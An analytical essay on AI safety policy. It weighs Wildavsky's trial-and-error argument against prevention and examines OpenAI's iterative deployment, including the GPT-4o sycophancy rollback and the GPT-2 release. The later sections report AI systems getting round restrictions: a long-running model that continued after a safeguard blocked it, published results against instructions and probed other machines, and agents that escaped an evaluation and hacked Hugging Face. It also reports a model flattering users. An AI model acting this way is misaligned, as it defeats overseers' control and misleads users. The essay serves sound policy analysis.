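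Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI trusted good numbers over a few people's impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

After the update, users complained that the model was too eager to please. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users' ratings had helped to cause the fault, and their complaints exposed it. Users rated one answer at a time, but when they complained they could describe how the model had changed overall.

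OpenAI's stated goal was sound, but its training target had drifted away from it. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The case resembles the largest group of cases in von Hippel and Tyre's factory study, in which the designers knew the relevant fact but did not act on it.

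OpenAI changed both the target and the rule for release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" but compared the fuller account that followed to a good report on a service outage. In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm done by malicious users. The new rule would matter most when users love a model but testers distrust it, which is also when it would be hardest for the company to follow.

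OpenAI did learn that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. This bears on the design goal itself, because flattery could do far more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone sharing a poem. Like the factory operators, ChatGPT's users had changed what they needed from the product by using it.

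### Who decides that something has failed

OpenAI could change GPT-4o's target because it controlled it and agreed that the update had failed. People harmed by a technology often can't change its design. In Leonia, New Jersey, navigation apps sent drivers through residential streets that were not built for the traffic. The app was working for a driver who saved ten minutes. The town could not alter the apps' algorithms, so it fined drivers without a yellow tag $200 each, as MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) describes.

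Karpf's *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* distinguishes two kinds of harm. In the first, a technology works as intended but creates new problems at scale. In the second, it doesn't work as advertised but spreads anyway. Apple's AirTags, small trackers for finding lost keys, caused the first kind when men slipped them into women's bags to track the women. Apple responded by alerting people when an unfamiliar AirTag was moving with them, but only if they owned Apple devices. The alerts partly changed what AirTags were designed to do, though Karpf thinks the misuse was predictable.

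His best-known example of the second kind is Theranos, a company that sold blood tests to the public using machines that did not work. Its leaders, Elizabeth Holmes and Sunny Balwani, bet that with enough time and money they could eventually deliver what they had promised. This worked for years, until medical device regulators stopped them. Patients cannot tell from a blood result that it is wrong, so customers could do little to correct the company, and its leaders had a strong incentive not to count the errors as failures. Karpf suspects that the two would never have gone to prison if they had worked in financial or advertising technology, where regulators are easier to ignore.

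Karpf gives several reasons why such faults last. People assume that the defects of a fast-improving technology are temporary. Companies use trade secrecy to stop outsiders from checking their products. Once a product is everywhere, people assume it must work, so wider use can make a fault harder to see. Karpf was writing soon after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and his example of a chatbot inventing a book is too old to be strong evidence about current models, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also cites Virginia Eubanks's research on American state agencies that automated their welfare services with bad data and hid the results from the public. This harmed claimants, who could not switch to another provider.

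Commercial measures can still push a company towards better goals. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, for research on long-term safety rather than for sales, and found that its customers overwhelmingly preferred it. Those customers could easily tell whether the model had done what they asked, and they lost time or money when it hadn't. Sales and ratings are a decent guide in such cases. They mislead when users cannot judge the product, as with blood tests and perhaps flattery, or when the harm falls on other people, as in Leonia. OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may suit the people who publish it but damage the information that everyone else relies on.

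Both objections apply to engagement, meaning how much time and attention people give a product. MITRE reports that YouTube built its recommendation system to hold viewers for as long as possible, and that the system promoted increasingly extreme videos as a result. MITRE did not measure this itself, so its report is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the mechanism is much like that of the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI's revised target, long-term satisfaction, should work better than engagement or the thumbs-up signal. It would catch flattery that people come to regret, but it would miss flattery they continue to enjoy and harm to anyone who isn't a user.

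MITRE recommends judging an AI system by its effect on people's lives and giving the communities it affects a vote on what counts as success. Karpf has more confidence in independent audits, penalties and limits on revenue. Either approach would give people who do not profit from the product some power over its goal. The regulators who stopped Theranos could treat a wrong blood result as a failure even when the company's tests sold well, but Leonia had no comparable power over the navigation apps.

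## The case for trial and error across society

In the cases so far, the lessons went mostly to the makers of a single product, as when De Havilland learned about aircraft cabins and OpenAI learned about flattery. Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly that a society ends up safer if it lets people try risky things than if it forbids them, even after counting the harm the trials do. He made the argument most fully in a 1988 book, but much of it already appears in a letter he wrote the week of a nuclear accident.

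### The letter on Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and the accident seemed to refute it. Four days later he explained why he disagreed in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*.

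Aaron Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for the rule that people may try a technology only after someone has shown it to be safe. He thought the rule would prevent people from doing anything new, because they learn how a new thing behaves by using it, and he wrote that the steam engine would never have passed. A developer who had to prove that no harm would occur would need to rule out one imaginable accident after another, at great expense.

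Wildavsky's argument is a good answer to people who demand guarantees of safety, but regulators seldom do. The Air Registration Board asked de Havilland to show that the Comet's cabin met a particular standard of strength, and then let the plane fly. Most disputes about new technologies are about how much evidence a regulator should ask for, which Wildavsky's argument leaves open.

Wildavsky objected to erring on the side of caution, which some people favor even though they accept that guarantees are impossible. He argued that a risk assessment already weights the chance of each outcome by how bad it would be, so adding extra caution at the end counts the badness twice. He was right if the assessment is complete, but if it may have left something out, extra caution covers the omission. For example, because Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge with a safety factor of six, it could bear substandard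 wire that he had not allowed for.

Wildavsky also insisted on comparing nuclear power with other energy sources available in the next decade at a price people would pay. He argued that refusing one risk means accepting another, and that expensive energy hurts the poor. He claimed no special attachment to nuclear power and would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources can fall back on the others when one fails. If nuclear power proved more dangerous than its rivals at a similar cost, he expected it to lose out to them. But competition would have that effect only if the people buying the electricity bore the danger, or if the power companies had to pay for it.

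### Searching for safety

The first page of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) quotes at length, describes safety as "largely an unknown for which society has to search". People often learn only afterwards whether a measure made them safer. Anticipation means preventing harm by predicting it and acting beforehand. To do this, people have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would stop it without making things worse. *Risk and Safety*, an article Wildavsky wrote with Adam Wildavsky, calls these requirements "large, often impossibly so".

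If nobody can list the dangers of a technology beforehand, people have to find some of them by trying it. In his letter, Wildavsky borrows a phrase from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who called the world "the largest laboratory". The first few people to try something find its faults before many others depend on it. First models are rarely reliable, but later builders start with the corrections already made, so people find and correct more faults as they run more trials.

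The history of X-rays partly bears this out. Later operators learned about burns from the pioneers' ruined hands, but not about leukaemia. People can learn from a trial only about dangers that appear soon enough and distinctly enough for someone to connect them with it. The case for trial and error also doesn't ensure that trials stay small, a problem Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had already discussed in 1986.

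Wildavsky also argued that a ban on trials stops people from discovering safer things. He held that the same acts and objects carry both safety and danger, so people can't reduce an old risk without taking on a new one. Chlorine in drinking water is a good example, although the Wildavskys mention it for another purpose. Chlorine forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, and they put the deaths from chlorinated tap water at 0.01 per 100,000 people a year. They also report that typhoid, which spreads through dirty water, killed 26.7 per 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century and almost none by 1950. Chlorine was responsible for only part of that decline. But if it prevented even one in a thousand of those typhoid deaths, it saved more people than the chloroform killed, and a city that refused chlorine until someone proved it harmless would have chosen the greater danger.

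His remaining premise is that wealth and variety make recovery easier. Resilience is the capacity to absorb unexpected harm, recover and learn from it. Because nobody knows which harm is coming, the resources that help must be general, such as money, knowledge, energy and competent organisations. The Wildavskys argue that societies accumulate these through trial and error, and that people in rich countries are healthier as a result. They cite the writer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

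Comparing rich countries with poor ones can't separate the effects of wealth from those of prevention, because rich countries also have sewers, safety inspectors and drug regulators. The American death rate from accidents has halved since 1900, but by the Wildavskys' own account, American safety regulation also expanded greatly in the second half of that period.

Wildavsky also thought that variety protects society against unexpected harms. Guarding against every conceivable risk, he argued, would raise costs until small firms could no longer compete, leaving activity concentrated in a few large organisations that all take the same precautions. Small harms would become rarer, but an unexpected one would be more likely to become a catastrophe, because every organisation would have the same weakness and few resources left to respond. He offered no measurements to support this, but the warning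 is still useful because people who write safety rules could easily overlook this danger.

### When prevention is the better choice

Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, and an invented example helps show that the right balance depends partly on how well a society can predict accidents. Suppose 1,000 different accidents are possible and five of them will happen, but nobody knows which five. Guarding against any one of them costs 1, and a country has 100 to spend. If it spends everything on prevention, it can guard against 100 of the possible accidents and will prevent, on average, half an accident. If it keeps the money, it can spend 20 on recovering from each of the five.

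If experts can narrow the list to 100 accidents that include the five, the same money prevents all 100. Better knowledge therefore favours anticipation, as the Wildavskys' list of requirements implies. The country also has to survive to spend its reserve, so it should probably guard first against any accident that would kill everybody, even an unlikely one.

Wildavsky accepted something close to this. In the letter, he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came, but he warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload it. In the book, according to its publisher's summary, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but holds that resilience is usually better. He also thought the balance depends on how much people trust their descendants to cope, since those with less trust will want to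 prevent more harm on their behalf.

This concession limits what Wildavsky's argument can support in a debate about AI. Anyone who uses it to reject a safety rule has to argue that people could recover from the harm, or that nobody understands the harm well enough to prevent it, and not just that the rule is preventive. Critics who expect an AI failure to be irreversible would say that it falls under his exception.

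### Wildavsky in AI policy

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has applied this thinking to AI. In the Technology Liberation Front article described earlier, he complains that precautionary rules treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", much as Wildavsky's letter compares trial without error to a "Kangaroo Court". In a 2023 R Street Institute study of AI and existential risk, Thierer assigns much of the work of governing AI to professional institutions and nongovernmental bodies, which have developed ethical norms for algorithms and draw attention to their risks. These groups can do this without forbidding anyone's experiment, but their norms mostly restrain people who already want to follow them, as with the Röntgen Society's code for X-ray operators.

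The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, used Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. AEI objected that the bill's drafters seemed to believe a government committee could choose the proper safety measures, whereas Wildavsky thought people have to search for them. AEI relied especially on his "rule of sacrifice", which says that a system as a whole stays stable only if its parts are free to take risks. It concluded from this that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, should be a cornerstone of AI safety.

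The rule of sacrifice works when a part can fail without harming the rest. A company can go bankrupt or an aircraft cabin can burst in a test tank, and everyone else carries on. A downloadable AI model is less clearly such a part, because people all over the world can run copies that its makers can't recall. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, which it could not have done if users had held their own copies.

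AEI also ignores Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm, although SB 1047 was aimed at catastrophes. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future people imagine. That may be a reason to doubt forecasts of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that society could recover from a catastrophe. Wildavsky denied that his rule requires particular people to give up life or limb. The X-ray pioneers lost both, so his denial is better evidence of what he intended than of how trial and error has worked.

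### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed version of this argument as it applies to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, and that this will take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improving a model from building products with it, and both from persuading people to change how they work. Organisations change slowly, even when a model improves suddenly. The productivity gains from electric power took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first generating station, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay in early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but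 so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so slow diffusion gives people time to correct errors. Early failures happen while few people depend on a system, and companies and regulators can respond before many do. Self-driving cars are a good example. Each round of driving produced data that improved the next, but safety concerns limited how much larger each round could be, so the process took more than two decades. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing the licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind.

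Cars are a favourable case for trial and error because a crash is visible and local, investigators can usually attribute it to one company, and somebody has the power to take that company's cars off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume such power will appear by itself, so they want regulators to act wherever AI acquires new uses with serious consequences. Regulators did this after the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, by introducing automatic trading halts.

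Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies go further than Wildavsky's idea of bouncing back, because they include steps taken before any harm occurs. Some protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. Others build the ability to respond, by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and making developers of high-stakes systems disclose more. Narayanan and Kapoor would also create early-warning systems, require companies to report harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and help network defenders adopt AI. They expect all these policies to be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

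They also favour more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, but concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Part of their programme therefore depends on their forecast being right, and they advise governments to pursue that part cautiously and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most policies of what they call nonproliferation, which limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences to build models and bans on open ones. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think that even successful limits would create fragility. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would appear in every product built on it, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s.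 A government that relied on keeping a model out of the wrong hands might also have no other defence ready when someone stole it.

This is a much better example of the concentrated risk Wildavsky warned about. But open release does not guarantee variety. If the best free model is much better than the others, thousands of companies may build on it. A flaw in it will then spread just as widely, and the model will be harder to withdraw.

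### Whether AI will spread slowly enough

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, beginning with the claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on people being cautious about safety, but their own essay includes a counterexample in which New York City launched a chatbot, apparently with too little testing, that told businesses to break the law.

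*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte of firms that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they were making at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five said it had a mature way of governing them. The survey suggests that many early users aren't waiting for safeguards, but it can't show how fast AI is spreading overall, because these firms aren't typical of the economy.

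Harmful uses may also spread faster than useful ones. *Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) reports an argument by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch that AI becomes dangerous at much lower reliability than it needs to replace workers. If a system succeeds at half its attempts, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5¹⁰), while an office that needs ten tasks in a row done correctly has a 0.1 per cent chance. The office will sensibly wait for a better system, but that won't slow the attacker.

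In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case about misuse rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had summarised their view as saying that technologies normally pass through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Thompson accepted their account of jobs but thought AI's dangers, some of them unknown even to its developers, justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell.

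They still set a high bar for restrictions. In the same essay, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause them or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that a rival state can match a leading model within months. But they see some value in testing models before release, a modest form of anticipation, because it could give defenders time to prepare and they don't expect diffusion alone to provide enough.

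In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which exposed a larger gap in the argument. Slow diffusion gave no protection, because the agents did the damage before any customer had adopted them. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

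They argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This is real evidence for their view, and it would be worse if the first rogue agents had been skilful. But the evidence comes entirely from incidents that somebody detected, so any agents that covered their tracks well would be missing from the sample. The incidents also don't show how much time people will have between the clumsy agents and the competent ones.

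They have therefore changed their recommendations, and now put most weight on AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want to slow frontier development through standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Control does nothing to stop people who deliberately misuse AI, so they still want defences across society.

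### Who pays for resilience

The Wildavskys expected economic growth to supply much of what resilience needs. Growth provides money, but people still have to spend it on backup systems, trained staff and spare capacity, most of which take time to put in place. If a faulty AI agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital can restore them only if it already has a backup.

In his paper, Jackson suggests that the harm from failures could cancel the gains from AI. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to respond. Jackson expects AI agents, which act quickly inside systems that are already complicated, to cause a steady stream of what he calls normal AI accidents. He accepts that small ones can be a healthy sign that people are experimenting and learning, but adds that at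 some point a company or even a country might be unable to bear the harm. Perrow began his book with the accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that society should give up nuclear power. Wildavsky also expected accidents, but he thought society should tolerate them and defended Three Mile Island as an error to learn from.

Jackson compares national competition in AI to a marathon in which the harm from accidents is a load of stones the runners have to carry. Success is measured by the net benefit each country accumulates. Suppose one country adopts AI immediately, gains 10 units of benefit a year and loses 6 of them to accidents. Another spends two years preparing, then gains 10 a year and loses only 2. The second country catches up after four years, when each has accumulated 16, and is ahead from then on. These numbers are invented and leave out the resources spent on preparation. Jackson's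 own scenarios are also hypothetical, and he deliberately ignores how benefits and harms are distributed among people, which matters a great deal in deciding whether to tolerate the accidents.

Still, his comparison of resilience to endurance training implies that companies and governments have to build resilience before a crisis. It also gives them a selfish reason to do so, which Wildavsky's argument mostly lacks. That reason is stronger when a company is protecting its own systems than when it is asked to protect strangers. An early-warning system or a free press benefits people who never paid for it, so companies left to themselves will probably provide too little of such things.

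Governments could fill the gap, but Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that they will. Their 2025 essay repeats a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, a danger with a much longer history than AI. In a passage of their 2026 essay quoted by the commentator Stephen Downes, they recognise that resilience needs action and investment from many more people than nonproliferation does. The obstacles they name are a sluggish federal government and politicians who find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes across society. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. Their case for permitting trial and error therefore depends on spending that governments have so far been reluctant to approve.

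## The case AI developers make for releasing systems step by step

The companies that build AI models decide for themselves when to release one and who may use it. OpenAI has written at length in defence of iterative deployment, which means learning from each release how to make the next one safer. Like Wildavsky, it holds that people find many dangers only by trying things. Unlike Wildavsky's, its argument also depends on a forecast about how AI will develop.

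### What OpenAI hopes to learn

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, by releasing weaker systems first, watching how they behaved in the world and adapting. It argued that planning without this experience was very hard, since most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and that gradual releases would leave people with fewer decisions they had only one chance to get right. A gradual transition would also give the public and governments time to adjust the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low.

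The developer's learning and society's adjustment are separate benefits, and they require different numbers of users. A developer might learn most of what it needs to know about a model's faults by closely watching a few hundred users, although rare kinds of misuse may appear only among millions. Society can adjust to a technology only if many people use it.

OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. The harms it had in mind included helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race between developers. It did not say what measurement would show that this had happened.

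OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly fills that gap. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose abilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a "Critical" model it requires safeguards during development too. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed the framework in April 2025 so that it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some logic, because withholding a model prevents less harm once people can get its equivalent elsewhere. But it means a rival's release could now be a reason for OpenAI to go ahead, even though in 2023 the company listed an unsafe race as a reason to hold back.

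OpenAI accepts that it may have to restrict some releases. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 web page, says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit it to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) adds that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly control them. On this view, developers have to learn from weaker systems how to control the most dangerous ones.

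### Whether today's system teaches about the next

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, with AI going from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, a developer would learn little from earlier systems and could rehearse only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, a developer can make the next system safer by studying the current one in use.

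The benefit of releasing models step by step depends on how many faults each model shares with the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model will have 100 dangerous faults, and that using the current model exposes four-fifths of the faults the two share. If they share 90, the developer learns of 72 in time and is surprised by the other 28. If they share only 20, it learns of 16 and is surprised by 84. Smaller steps between models should increase the overlap. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little.

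OpenAI's evidence for continuity is that models have steadily become more useful, but the argument depends on their faults changing steadily too. A crack in a Comet airliner's cabin grew a little with every flight until the cabin suddenly burst. Similarly, a model's abilities could improve smoothly until it can do something that its safeguards had seemed to prevent, when in fact the model had just been unable to do it.

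OpenAI's own writings give reasons to doubt the case for step-by-step release. The company grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also expects capability jumps over the next few years at least as large as those of the previous three. In 2023, OpenAI thought that even a transition to advanced AI that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages, as AI accelerated its own development. Developers would then have less time to learn from each system, just as those lessons became most important.

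### The dispute over GPT-2

On its 2025 page, OpenAI says it was too cautious with GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019, because it expected AI to advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, says this is wrong.

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would misuse the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative, with some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI then carried out a staged release, in which a developer widens access to a system in steps, each conditional on the results of the previous one. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019),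 says that the gaps between steps left time to analyse risks and benefits.

The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The first had 124 million. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. It gave four research organisations early access to the full model. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that malicious use of the August version or a partner's findings could change this.

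A staged release can inform later release decisions. Researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people how credible they found text from different versions of its model. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each version was roughly twice the size of the one before, but the first doubling raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since it would deceive people only slightly better than the version already public. However, the survey tested the full model before its release, so getting this evidence did not require releasing it.

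After releasing the smaller versions to the public, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI still released the full model. Withholding it had become less effective, because by August more than five other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. With a staged release, OpenAI could stop before publishing the next version, but it could not take back those it had already published.

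According to Nolan, Brundage said this process "foreshadowed" iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but nobody knew that in February 2019. He was more worried that the 2025 page set a burden of proof requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company held anything back.

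The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the history. They describe fears about misuse and a plan to learn in steps, much as OpenAI now recommends. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it changed the page. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier wording in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2 and treated weak systems with "disproportionate" caution. The page now says that OpenAI "initially didn't release" the model and calls the caution "outsized". The new wording acknowledges that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, but still attributes the delay to a belief in discontinuity.

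### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's best-documented example of learning from deployment comes from 2026, when it gave some of its staff, but not the public, access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and monitored the results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the model did things the company's evaluations had not captured.

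Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published its results on a public website, as the task's rules called for, although it had also been told to post them only on an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve, and carried on after a safeguard blocked it.

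OpenAI explains that its tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. Many of its safeguards also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. The case is awkward for the continuity premise because greater persistence, which sounds like a modest improvement, enabled this model to get past restrictions that had stopped earlier ones.

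The company paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new evaluations out of the failures, and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause the work and alert the user.
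- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of the internal settings where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's systems without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

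The replay is decent evidence that the safeguards would catch a repeat of these failures, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing what had gone wrong in those same settings. The model also may not have attempted the same misbehaviour the second time, and OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. The quiet weeks afterwards are encouraging, but a failure that the monitor missed might have gone unnoticed.

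OpenAI could learn from these failures because few people were using the model, the company was watching them, and it could withdraw the model at any time. The company also had a record of what the model had done and much of its reasoning, which made the causes of failures easier to trace than they were for the early X-ray workers.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. This is plausible, but the incidents do not support it very well. The unauthorised publication happened while OpenAI was testing the model on a public benchmark, and the attempt to get private solutions also involved an evaluation's systems. Longer tests, with someone watching the whole task, might have exposed both tendencies before any employee used the model for ordinary work.

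Internal use did not contain all the effects either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but other people had already built on them in their own entries to the benchmark. The leak was harmless, but nobody could reverse it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such incidents to a new aircraft falling on people who weren't passengers. He was also referring to a worse incident, the attack on Hugging Face. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that risk increases when a model enters internal use, because employees can give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code.

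### Checking the company's account

OpenAI chose which of the long-running model's failures to describe and which to call minor. Transformer found that it disclosed the unauthorised publication at least ten weeks after the event, and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. No law had required OpenAI to withdraw the model. One employee thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this set back its own research. The decision does suggest that OpenAI will accept a moderate setback for safety, but withdrawing a product that customers pay for would cost it much more than pausing internal use.

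Outsiders have since gained some ability to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.

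Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even narrow access could let an outsider check whether failures that OpenAI calls minor really are minor.

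### Gradual progress can still be fast

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a reply to OpenAI's 2025 page in a series whose pieces represent only their authors' views. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend one would extrapolate from past data. Such a trend can be smooth but very steep. OpenAI's page expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and expects the resulting world to differ from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. The response argues that such an upheaval would not be safe just because it was predictable.

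Suppose a government needs two years to understand a new kind of system and pass a law about it, and a much more capable system appears every six months. Even if progress is steady, four more generations will have appeared by the time the law takes effect. This is a bigger problem for OpenAI's hope that society will adapt than for its hope of learning as a developer. The company apparently found the fault in its long-running model, fixed it and restored the model within months, and few legislatures could act that quickly.

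The response also objects to how OpenAI handles uncertainty. OpenAI says it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The response argues that scientists need not run an experiment they expect to kill everyone. It also argues that a company which thinks its product could cause extinction should have to show that it won't, and that OpenAI has reversed this burden of proof. OpenAI's plan relies on more intelligent AI to help make superintelligence safe. OpenAI itself calls this approach unproven, and nobody knows whether AI will be able to do this before it can cause a catastrophe.

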